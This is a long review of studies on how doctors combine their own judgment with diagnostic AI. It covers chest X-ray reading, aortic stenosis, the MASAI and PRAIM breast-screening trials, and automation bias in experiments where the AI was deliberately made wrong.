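Distrust of the tool doesn't explain the underweighting well. The radiologists studied 50 example cases with CheXpert's output before they began, and in a survey afterwards only 16% called it inaccurate. In a separate fact-checking experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky traced the same habit to people's overconfidence in their own judgment. If that holds for radiologists, publishing better accuracy figures for the AI won't change how they use it much.

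One possible remedy is to have the reader report her own probability before seeing the AI's, then have software combine the two for her. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that an ideal combination would reach an AUC of 0.88, although radiologists might adjust the probabilities they report once they knew how the software used them. Moehring, in remarks published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, suggests training AI tools to concentrate on information that people are not already using. Such a tool might be less accurate alone but more useful to a radiologist, because its evidence would overlap less with hers.

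### Who gains from the AI?

If inexperienced or weak readers gained the most, a hospital would know whom to give the tool to. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for this pattern among 140 of the same radiologists, this time across 15 findings. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's, on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI's effect on error ranged from a 1.4-point reduction for one radiologist to a 1.3-point increase for another. For the broadest question, whether the X-ray was abnormal at all, it ranged from a 5.6-point reduction to an 8.9-point increase.

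Years of experience did not predict which radiologists gained from the AI, and neither did specialising in chest imaging or having used AI tools before. The radiologists' errors without AI ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points, a much wider spread than the AI's effects. Those who read better without the AI generally still read better with it.

Weak readers didn't reliably gain more from the AI either. A radiologist who misreads an X-ray through bad luck will probably do better on the next attempt, with or without help. If researchers use the same cases to measure her skill and her improvement, they count the bad luck as low skill and the recovery as a benefit of the AI. When Yu and colleagues deliberately used the same cases for both, each extra point of unassisted error seemed to add about 0.36 points of benefit. When they measured skill on one set of patients and benefit on another, the relationship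 was no longer statistically significant. A hospital that gives a tool to its worst performers of the past quarter and then sees them improve may be mistaking the same kind of recovery for a benefit of the tool.

The accuracy of the AI's result did predict its effect. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the panel's, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by 16.8 points. Such large errors were rare (371 assessments, compared with about 176,000 in the accurate group), but the radiologists evidently missed many of them. In terms of the earlier accounting, they corrected too small a share of the AI's errors.

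Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, returned to all 227 radiologists and examined another trait, calibration, which is how closely a person's average confidence matches her accuracy. Among equally accurate radiologists, the better calibrated gained more from the AI, and among equally calibrated ones, the less accurate gained more. This makes sense, because a reader needs to know how often she is wrong to know when to defer. But the effects were small: one standard deviation of calibration was associated with about half a percentage point of extra accuracy, and the link was no longer statistically significant when Martin measured calibration in another common way. Calibration is not yet a basis for choosing who gets the tool. Yu and colleagues advise testing each radiologist with the tool on cases like those she will see.

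All three analyses concern one model from 2019 and readers who were new to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in a large US hospital system as they used a commercial tool on patients with suspected blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. After five years of use, some still rejected half of the AI's positive results while others accepted nearly all of them, and experience was again not clearly related to agreement with the AI.

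The researchers also recorded how often each radiologist hovered the mouse over an alert to inspect it. Those who inspected about a quarter of alerts accepted 91% of the flagged clots, compared with 81% both for those who inspected very few and for those who inspected nearly half. One radiologist may therefore be ignoring the tool while another with the same override rate is checking it closely. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell whether the drop from 30% to 12% was learning or growing automation bias, because they had no independent diagnosis for most patients.

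Newer models may help readers more. In *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation (2025)*, six radiologists assigned mammograms to BI-RADS categories with and without a recent model. With the model, performance averaged over the categories rose from 46.1% to 56.4% for mid-level readers and from 51.1% to 55.0% for seniors. Both groups therefore did better with the AI than either they or the AI (52.9%) did alone, and they also read faster. But with only six readers in three experience groups, one unusual reader could change the results. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of AI for three-dimensional mammography, found no significant improvement from assistance for junior or senior radiologists.

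### Less variation is not the same as less error

When readers all move towards the same AI output, they tend to agree with each other more, but the benefit to patients depends on whether that output is right. Radiologists shown CheXpert's output moved closer to it but no closer to the panel. A hospital that tracked only agreement among its radiologists could easily have recorded this as progress.

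A trial of heart ultrasound allows a closer look because its AI was nearly always right. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) asked five cardiologists at one Arkansas hospital to read 200 stored echocardiograms. Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, and severe cases may need a new valve. Expert cardiologists had already reviewed the scans and judged that half of the patients had severe stenosis. Each of the five cardiologists read every scan once with the AI's result and once without, at least four weeks apart. The software, EchoSolv AS, analyses measurements taken during the scan, not the images.

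Without the AI, the cardiologists missed 20.6% of the severe cases, and individual miss rates ranged from 6% to 54%. Most of the misses were low-gradient cases, in which the valve is narrow but the pressure difference across it is small enough to look reassuring, often because the heart is pumping little blood. EchoSolv AS flagged all 100 severe cases, but the cardiologists still missed 16.2% of them when they had its results.

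| | Severe cases missed, per 100 | Other patients called severe, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologists without AI | 20.6 | about 6 |
| Cardiologists with AI | 16.2 | about 7 |
| AI alone | 0 | 18 |

The paper doesn't report the cardiologists' false alarms, but they follow from its AUCs if each reader gave a simple yes or no, since the AUC is then the average of sensitivity and specificity. Under that assumption, the cardiologists removed more than half of the AI's false alarms, all of which were patients with moderate stenosis, but missed 16 severe cases that the AI had caught. Many cardiologists would call that a bad trade, especially as Playford and colleagues argue that some of the moderate cases deserved a closer look anyway.

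The improvement over unassisted reading was small. Across the five readers, total misses fell from 103 to 81, and about 75 of those 81 were low-gradient cases. AUC, the trial's primary outcome, rose from 0.865 to 0.883, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.064).

Playford and colleagues also report that the AI made the cardiologists more consistent, but the result depends on the measure. Agreement on the diagnosis, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.641 to 0.667, which they describe as not significant. Referral for further tests improved significantly, its AUC rising from 0.787 to 0.823. They call this more uniform referral, although AUC doesn't measure how well readers agree. Reading time changed most clearly, falling from 6.0 minutes to 4.5. Practice may explain some of that drop, because in the first session every cardiologist read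 100 scans without the AI before reading any with it.

An analysis that left out one cardiologist did find a significant gain in AUC. The researchers chose whom to exclude after seeing the results, and they describe this reader as having low sensitivity and resisting change. But if their five-reader and four-reader averages are both right, the excluded cardiologist must have caught about 86% of severe cases with and without the AI, compared with 78% for the other four when unassisted. The main result, which includes all five readers, is more reliable.

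The software's perfect score should also be treated with some caution. EchoSolv AS automatically applies guideline thresholds for valve area, blood velocity and pressure, and the researchers used much the same thresholds to define severe stenosis. The software's sensitivity was 82.2% in an earlier US validation study. Echo IQ, the manufacturer, sponsored the trial, employs one of the authors and pays consulting fees to two others.

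If the five cardiologists had accepted every output, they would have agreed perfectly and missed no severe case, but all five would have called the same 18 moderate cases severe. With a tool that missed low-gradient stenosis, they would have agreed just as perfectly while all missing cases that at least one of five independent readers might have caught. A second reader protects patients only if she makes her mistakes on different patients from the first. Hospitals therefore need to measure error directly, against later tests or an expert panel, rather than rely on growing agreement.

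### Assigning cases by confidence

If radiologists combine their own evidence with the AI's so badly, it may be better to keep the two separate. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if a hospital used CheXpert's prediction to send each case to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who sees the prediction. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and varied the cost of a missed finding. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide nearly every case when a miss costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should read up to 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the prediction. Even where seeing CheXpert's prediction made radiologists more accurate, CheXpert alone was more accurate than they were. The assignment of cases with the fewest costly errors would also save the hospital $4.90 a case in radiologists' time. If radiologists combined evidence perfectly,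 they should instead see the AI's prediction in most of the cases they read.

To do this, a hospital would first need to know that the AI's low-confidence cases are the ones it gets wrong, and how people perform on those same cases, because an X-ray that is hard for the software may also be hard for the radiologist. Konuk, Welch and colleagues examined both questions for ovarian tumours in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*. They used ultrasound images from 3,652 patients and assessments by 66 doctors, with the correct diagnosis established by tissue examination. Doctors also made more mistakes when the model's confidence was low, but the model's accuracy fell faster, so below a certain level of confidence the doctors did better. Sending doctors only the cases below that level gave better results than either the doctors or the model alone, while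 sending them more cases made the results worse.

The best cut-off varied widely. With one way of estimating confidence, the model should have decided 60% of cases, and with another 95%. Doctors had to take a larger share of cases from hospitals whose images the model had not trained on. Konuk and colleagues warn that a cut-off chosen on one set of data may not work at a new hospital or on a different ultrasound machine, so each site would need its own cases with known diagnoses to set one. They also picked the best-performing confidence measures and cut-offs after seeing the results, which makes the combined system look somewhat better than it is.

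Both studies simulated their combined systems using readings that people had already made. Real referrals might change how people read. A radiologist who receives only the cases the AI was unsure about will learn that they are difficult, even if she never sees the AI's prediction, and may start to call more of them abnormal. Agarwal and colleagues leave this possibility to future work, and only a trial in which the hospital routes patients this way could measure it. Breast-screening programmes have begun to run such trials, using an AI risk score to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram.

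The calculation for airspace opacity covers one finding at a time, but a radiologist reports everything in a chest X-ray. Suppose an AI is confident about each of 15 findings in 95% of X-rays. If uncertain findings occurred independently, it would be confident about all 15 in only 46% of X-rays, and a person would have to read the rest. In practice, uncertain findings tend to cluster in the same difficult images, so the share would be higher than 46%, but the saving would still be smaller than the single-finding figures suggest. The hospital would also have to keep sending a random sample of the AI's confident cases to radiologists, since otherwise nobody would notice if the AI started making confident errors.

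## Breast screening: a gain in cancers found with fewer human readings

Radiologists have used software to help read mammograms since 1998, when the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD). The software marks suspicious spots on the image, and the radiologist decides whether any of them justifies recalling the woman for further tests. Medicare raised its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*).

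### Thousands of false marks

In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 test cases with and without CAD. With CAD, 17 of them found more cancers, but all 19 also recalled more women, with increases ranging from 5% to 94%.

Clinics that adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) recalled more women without clearly finding more cancers. When seven US facilities adopted it between 1998 and 2002, their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and their biopsy rate rose by a fifth. The number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that increase could easily have been due to chance.

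Later studies found smaller losses of specificity, or none. In an analysis of 1.6 million mammograms summarised by NEJM Clinician, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% at facilities that adopted CAD, and sensitivity did not change. Lehman and colleagues then compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way.

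CAD could fail to help because its false marks far outnumber the extra cancers it might find. Even on the generous assumption that it leads radiologists to one extra cancer per 1,000 women, Lehman and colleagues estimate that it would also put 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on those women's images. If there were 3,000, a reader who wrongly acted on one in a hundred, each in a different woman, would recall 30 healthy women and lose three percentage points of specificity, which is what the seven facilities lost. She could avoid this by dismissing marks more readily, but then she would probably dismiss some true ones too.

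Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had left it unmarked, an error of omission in the sense used earlier. Among 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. The researchers advise caution because this result comes from a subgroup, and only 12% of those radiologists' readings were without CAD.

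The randomized trial *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* was more favourable to CAD, but it tested a different use. It compared one reader using CAD with two readers without it, and concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers.

### Who gets a second reader

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. A meta-analysis cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* found that the second reading detects about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. Detecting one more cancer therefore takes roughly 2,300 extra readings, and many countries are short of radiologists.

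The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could reserve the second reader for the women most likely to need one. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to ordinary double reading without AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). The software, Transpara, gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

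Readers saw the score from the start. Transpara could also mark suspicious spots, but the researchers told readers to look at the image first and turn the marks on at the end. The researchers made marks available only for scores of 8 and above, to limit distraction and false alarms. They also told readers to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. A radiologist still made every recall decision and could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

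For 100,000 women, double reading takes 200,000 readings. If a tenth of the women get two readers and the rest get one, the total is

$$90{,}000 \times 1 + 10{,}000 \times 2 = 110{,}000$$

which is 45% fewer. In general, if a share *q* of women get two readers, the saving is (1 − *q*)/2, so it can never exceed half as long as someone reads every mammogram. In the trial itself, radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, a saving of 44.2%. Both totals include consensus meetings.

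### More cancers found, and perhaps fewer missed

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the rate of interval cancers, which the trial was designed to measure. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Lund University, which ran the trial, gives the raw counts in *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

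| | AI-supported reading (53,043 women) | Double reading (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more cancers found, so there were almost no extra false alarms. CAD had never achieved this in ordinary practice. The same radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so better readers can't explain the difference. But the radiologists knew which group they were reading for and may have been more alert when they had the AI.

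Lund University reports 12% fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), but the difference may be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If the two ways of reading were equally good, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance about four times in ten.

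The trial did establish non-inferiority. The researchers decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the saved readings, and the upper limit of 18% is just inside that margin. They chose the size of the trial for this test. If AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers by 12%, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of showing it. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive only.

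The significant improvement in sensitivity (p = 0.031) also needs some interpretation. If all 76 extra cancers found at screening would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers than the control group, but it had 11 fewer. Counting both screen-detected and interval cancers, doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although random assignment should have given the groups about the same number of women with cancer.

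Chance may account for part of that gap. The rest must be cancers that are still undiagnosed in the control group. Some will appear at the next screening or later, and screening is meant to find those early. Others might never have caused symptoms. Detecting either kind raises measured sensitivity, even though women with the second kind are treated without benefit.

The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. About half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade, and there was no increase in the lowest grade, which is the most likely to be harmless. The researchers plan to compare the groups at the next screening round, which should show how many of the control group's missing cancers are found then.

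### A warning only after the reader has decided

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites in Germany. Two radiologists still read every woman's mammograms. The AI software, Vara MG, tagged about 57% of mammograms as normal, and readers could see that tag in their worklist. It also classed about 1.5% as highly suspicious but did not show this to the reader at first. If the reader judged one of these mammograms unsuspicious, an alert showed the suspicious region and prompted the reader to reconsider.

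Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, readers saw this alert for 2,233. They changed their assessment for 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is one cancer for about every 11 alerts, whereas CAD produced thousands of marks for each extra cancer, even on a generous estimate. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would have missed all 204 without the alert, but the other reader might have caught some of them. The researchers also can't yet tell whether readers were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts, because any cancers among those women may take two or three years to appear.

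After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

PRAIM was not randomized, so the adjustment matters a great deal. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the ones the AI had tagged as normal, then switched for the rest to their usual software, which had better tools for difficult cases and made consensus conferences easier. This switching left the control group with a larger share of suspicious mammograms, so the researchers had to change their planned analysis. The new method gave the most weight to comparisons in which a reader was about equally likely to use the AI or not.

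Before adjustment, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, while recalls were 44.5 and 38.4. The adjustment increased the gain in cancers found and turned a 16% excess of recalls into a slight reduction. The result held up under several alternative methods, and a placebo analysis, in which there should have been no effect, found almost none. These checks are decent evidence for the adjustment, but they can't rule out every difference between the groups as random assignment would. Some of the study's authors are affiliated with Vara, the manufacturer.

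The extra cancers in PRAIM are more worrying than those in MASAI because more than half were in situ. In situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could have been due to chance.

### What the human readers contributed

Neither study had a group in which AI alone decided whom to recall, so neither shows how much the radiologists improved or worsened the software's results. MASAI measured only the final result of a package that included scores, marks, an instruction about the top 1%, and one or two readers, any of which could have produced the gain.

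MASAI shows that radiologists removed many potential false alarms. If the programme had recalled every woman with a score of 10, it would have recalled about 5,300 of the 53,043 women in the AI group, but it recalled 1,110. A stricter cut-off would have reduced recalls without human help, but it would have missed more cancers. The published results don't show whether software with a well-chosen cut-off would have done better or worse than the radiologists.

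The German figures give a partial answer for mammograms that the software tagged as normal. Readers in the AI group overrode that tag and recalled 1,905 women, of whom 20 had cancer. That is about 94 women recalled without cancer for each cancer found, compared with about six across the whole AI group. Readers who used the AI viewer averaged 39 seconds on each normal-tagged mammogram. At that speed, one reader would need almost 1,700 hours to read all 154,891, or 84 hours for each of the 20 cancers, and a second reader would double that time.

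Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read these mammograms. Readings would have fallen by 56.7%, more than MASAI's scheme could save, and recalls by 15%. The programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers than ordinary double reading, almost the same gain as when radiologists read these mammograms too. But the calculation counts only cancers that somebody found, so it omits those that both the software and the readers missed, which would appear later as interval cancers. It also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms as they do now.

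When researchers test AI alone on stored mammograms, the software may flag a woman whom the radiologists cleared. Nobody examined her further at the time, so the researchers need later diagnoses to judge whether the flag was a false alarm. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, published in March 2026, used 39 months of follow-up to test Google's mammography software on 115,973 mammograms from five services of Britain's National Health Service. AI alone had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first human reader.

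These sensitivities are much lower than MASAI's, presumably because the longer follow-up includes cancers that were hard or impossible to see at the time of the scan. The specificity met the researchers' standard for non-inferiority, but a drop of 0.9 points would mean nine more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer if AI alone decided on recall. In a simulation with the AI as the second reader, cancer detection rose by 17.7% and reading time fell by 32%.

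They then ran the software at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The mammograms differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold for flagging a woman needed resetting. A similar shift would change the number of readings in a programme that assigns readers by score. If the share of women scoring 10 rose from a tenth to a fifth, 100,000 women would need 120,000 readings instead of 110,000. If scores shifted downwards, there would be fewer readings, but some women with cancer would lose their second reader and nobody would notice immediately.

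In such a programme, a single radiologist who already knows the AI's score reads the mammograms of nine women in ten. If that score is wrongly low, the radiologist may read the mammogram less carefully, much as experienced radiologists followed the invented suggestions in the BI-RADS experiment. In MASAI, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. All 16 of its readers worked in the same unit, so the trial provides little evidence of how a more varied group would perform. Lund University says that many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI-supported screening, and their results could provide that evidence if they track interval cancers for each reader.

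Lång told the radiology news site AuntMinnie that the MASAI team is running Transpara on the control group's mammograms (Allegretto, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*; the headline reverses the interval-cancer result). This will let the researchers compare how radiologists read high-scoring and low-scoring mammograms with and without the AI. They are also checking which interval cancers were visible on the original images. These analyses should show whether the AI made readers more attentive to high scores or less attentive to low ones.

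### Whether the saved readings pay for the software

MASAI's cost-effectiveness analysis was still under way when the interval-cancer results came out in January 2026, but the trial's counts give a rough break-even point. Radiologists made 2.07 readings per woman in the control group and 1.15 in the AI group, a difference of 0.92. On reading costs alone, the software therefore pays for itself if analysing one mammogram costs less than about nine-tenths as much as a radiologist's reading. The readings it saves are probably cheaper than average, though, because most are second readings of low-risk mammograms. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the rest.

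Further tests and treatment for the extra women diagnosed add to the cost, but earlier treatment may save money and lives later. Estimating that balance requires a model that extends well beyond the trial. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness of AI-assisted digital* simulates hypothetical women over their lifetimes and compares double reading with four ways of using AI. The value of finding these cancers early depends on how many would have become dangerous, which is not yet known from MASAI.

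In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so AI can't save a second reading. It adds a cost that is justified only if it improves health. *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening* uses published data on the accuracy of one product, Saige-Dx, to model the effects of adding it to three-dimensional mammography every two years for women aged 40 to 74. Such estimates should be checked against results in clinics, because CAD had also looked accurate on selected mammograms, but Lehman and colleagues reported that it was costing more than $400 million a year without increasing the number of cancers found.

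## Heart sounds: whether physicians notice that the AI is failing

The mammography software in the Swedish and German studies seems to have worked normally throughout. But a tool that is accurate when a hospital buys it can fail later because of a technical fault, a cyberattack or a change in the data it receives. The clinicians who use it are supposed to guard against such failures, which they can do only if they notice them. To test whether they would, Schlicker and colleagues deliberately made an AI for classifying heart sounds fail.

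### Forty recordings

The 48 participants were 11 experienced doctors, 19 resident physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 recordings through headphones and classified the heart in each as normal or abnormal. Abnormal meant a murmur or similar noise, not an irregular rhythm. A screen showed the patient's sex and age group, where on the chest the sound came from, and two pictures of the sound. Participants could replay a recording as often as they liked.

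The researchers told the physicians beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations by hand so that it got worse with each block of ten recordings. Every block contained five normal and five abnormal hearts.

| Block | AI accuracy | Normal hearts it called abnormal | Abnormal hearts it called normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 3 | 1 |
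| 3 | 50% | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0% | 5 | 5 |

In the last block the researchers also paired each sound with pictures of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Half of the participants were AI-first and half were AI-second. The AI-second group's initial answers provide the unassisted baseline.

Accuracy with the AI fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. The AI-second group's initial answers did not get significantly worse, so the recordings can't have become much harder. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said it had become less reliable, while the other 30 did not, even though they had just seen ten wrong recommendations in a row.

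### What the participants added in each block

In the first block, participants did worse than the AI alone. The joint-accuracy formula gives

$$0.815 = 0.9(1-f) + 0.1c$$

where *f* is the share of correct outputs that participants wrongly overrode and *c* is the share of wrong outputs that they corrected. The published averages don't give the two separately, but they do set limits. If participants never caught the AI's one error, they must have overridden 9% of its correct outputs, and if they always caught it, 21%.

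In the second and third blocks, participants did better than the AI alone but worse than the unassisted baseline, so they would have done better to ignore the AI. By the third block, beating the AI took little skill, because it was right only half the time on a yes-or-no question, the same as random guessing.

In the last block only *c* counted. Every AI recommendation was wrong, so participants who realized this could have scored 100% by reversing them all. For AI-second participants, every switch to the AI's answer was a harmful change, from a right answer to a wrong one.

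### A failing AI looks like a run of hard cases

Schlicker and colleagues mention no feedback on which answers were right when they describe the procedure, so participants' main clue that the AI was failing was their own disagreement with it. This makes it less surprising that so few of them noticed.

Suppose a listener is right 80% of the time and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI were 96% accurate, as promised, she would disagree with it on about 2.2 recordings in ten. The AI would be wrong in only 14% of those disagreements, so deferring to it would be sensible. If the AI's accuracy fell to 90%, she would disagree on 2.6 recordings in ten, and at 60%, on 4.4. At 60% she would be right in almost three-quarters of the disagreements, but she would notice only that they had become somewhat more common, which harder recordings or fatigue would also cause. The problem would be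 hard to miss only in the last block, where she would disagree with the AI on eight recordings in ten.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants blamed themselves. In the AI-second group, participants' confidence in their initial answers fell as the AI got worse, although those answers were no less accurate. Their confidence was significantly lower by the third block, but their trust in the AI was not significantly lower until the fourth. Participants had been told that the AI was 96% accurate, so they may have doubted their own judgment before they doubted the tool. The researchers call this finding exploratory and say it needs further validation.

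The order of the two declines may also partly reflect how the researchers measured them. Over the whole experiment, trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, and confidence after seeing the AI's output fell almost as much, from 3.39 to 3.04. But trust ratings varied two to three times as much from person to person, and the researchers collected them only after every fifth recording. A drop of the same size takes longer to become statistically significant in a noisier measure.

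### Judging before seeing the AI

AI-second is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people think a case through before they can use the AI's answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected the AI-second group to catch more errors because physicians who had already formed a view would treat the AI's output as one more piece of evidence instead of starting from it.

Answering before seeing the AI's output did not help. The two groups had nearly the same accuracy overall, and in the last block, where an independent view should have helped most, the AI-second group scored 52.1% and the AI-first group 64.6%. The AI-second participants had committed to an answer ten times, often correctly, but then abandoned so many of those answers that they scored close to chance.

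This is weak evidence that cognitive forcing does harm. The 95% confidence interval for the gap, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 2 points in favour of AI-second to 27 points in favour of AI-first. Because the groups' overall scores were so close, the AI-second group must have been slightly ahead across the first three blocks. But the experiment does undermine the assumption that an independent first judgment is enough to protect people from a bad tool.

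Cognitive forcing has worked elsewhere. In the randomized experiment *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers who made their own judgment first were less likely to repeat the AI's misleading advice. They had to produce a teaching plan and a reason for it, which may have given them something specific to compare with the advice. A participant who has only answered "normal" or "abnormal" has much less to defend. Asking physicians to note what they heard, and when in the heartbeat, would test cognitive forcing more fairly.

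The heart-sound experiment has other limits. The blocks always came in the same order, so order effects could have contributed to the decline. The AI also went from good to useless within 40 recordings, whereas a real malfunction may be subtler or come and go. The researchers can't separate the effect of the always-wrong recommendations from that of the mismatched pictures. The mismatch alone probably didn't cause the errors, because the AI-second group gave its initial answers with the same pictures on the screen, but it may have made participants easier to sway. Participants also had no patient, vital signs or history to check, any of which might have exposed a wrong recommendation. However, they didn't face the pressure of other patients waiting, which might have led to more errors.

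### How much experience helps

Professional experience made no difference to Schlicker and colleagues' results, but it did in the BI-RADS experiment with 27 radiologists. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) first built up the radiologists' trust in an invented AI with ten mammograms for which its suggestions were all correct, then showed them 40 more, some with wrong suggestions.

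| Experience | Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Accuracy over all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is the average of the other two accuracy figures, weighted for 28 correct suggestions and 12 wrong ones. Accepting every suggestion would have scored 70%, and only the very experienced radiologists did better, by a small margin. The groups hardly differed when the suggestion was right, so experience helped almost entirely by raising *c*, the share of wrong outputs that readers corrected. The inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could send healthy women for further tests.

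Dratsch and colleagues did not report how the radiologists read the same mammograms without suggestions. Some of the 12 may have been difficult anyway, so the wrong advice may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, made that comparison for a different kind of error, cancers that the AI failed to mark. Ten readers from Britain's breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases, including 14 such cancers, without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial tool. On those 14 cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

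The same readers coped well with the tool's false alarms. Their specificity rose from 21% to 39% on 14 cancer-free cases that the tool had marked. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers conclude that vendors should focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks. But cases with more marks took longer to read, with a median of 25 seconds for those with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. The researchers chose the cases so that the tool was wrong in 28 of the 60, far more often than it would be in practice.

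Very experienced readers may resist false alarms completely. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study with nine readers, the software marked bulges in brain arteries that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. This result doesn't show that experience protects against the errors that matter most in screening, because Taib and colleagues' readers were also experienced, and the absence of a mark misled them.

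Dratsch suggests safeguards in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, but his experiment did not test them. Software could show a confidence level for each output, and hospitals could teach users how the software produces its outputs and make sure they feel accountable for their decisions.

### When the patients' recovery contradicts the AI

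Clinicians sometimes find out whether the AI was right from whether the patient recovers. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians learn from this. They analysed the answers of 223 doctors from an online survey platform, in two experiments about an invented disease and an unproven drug. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

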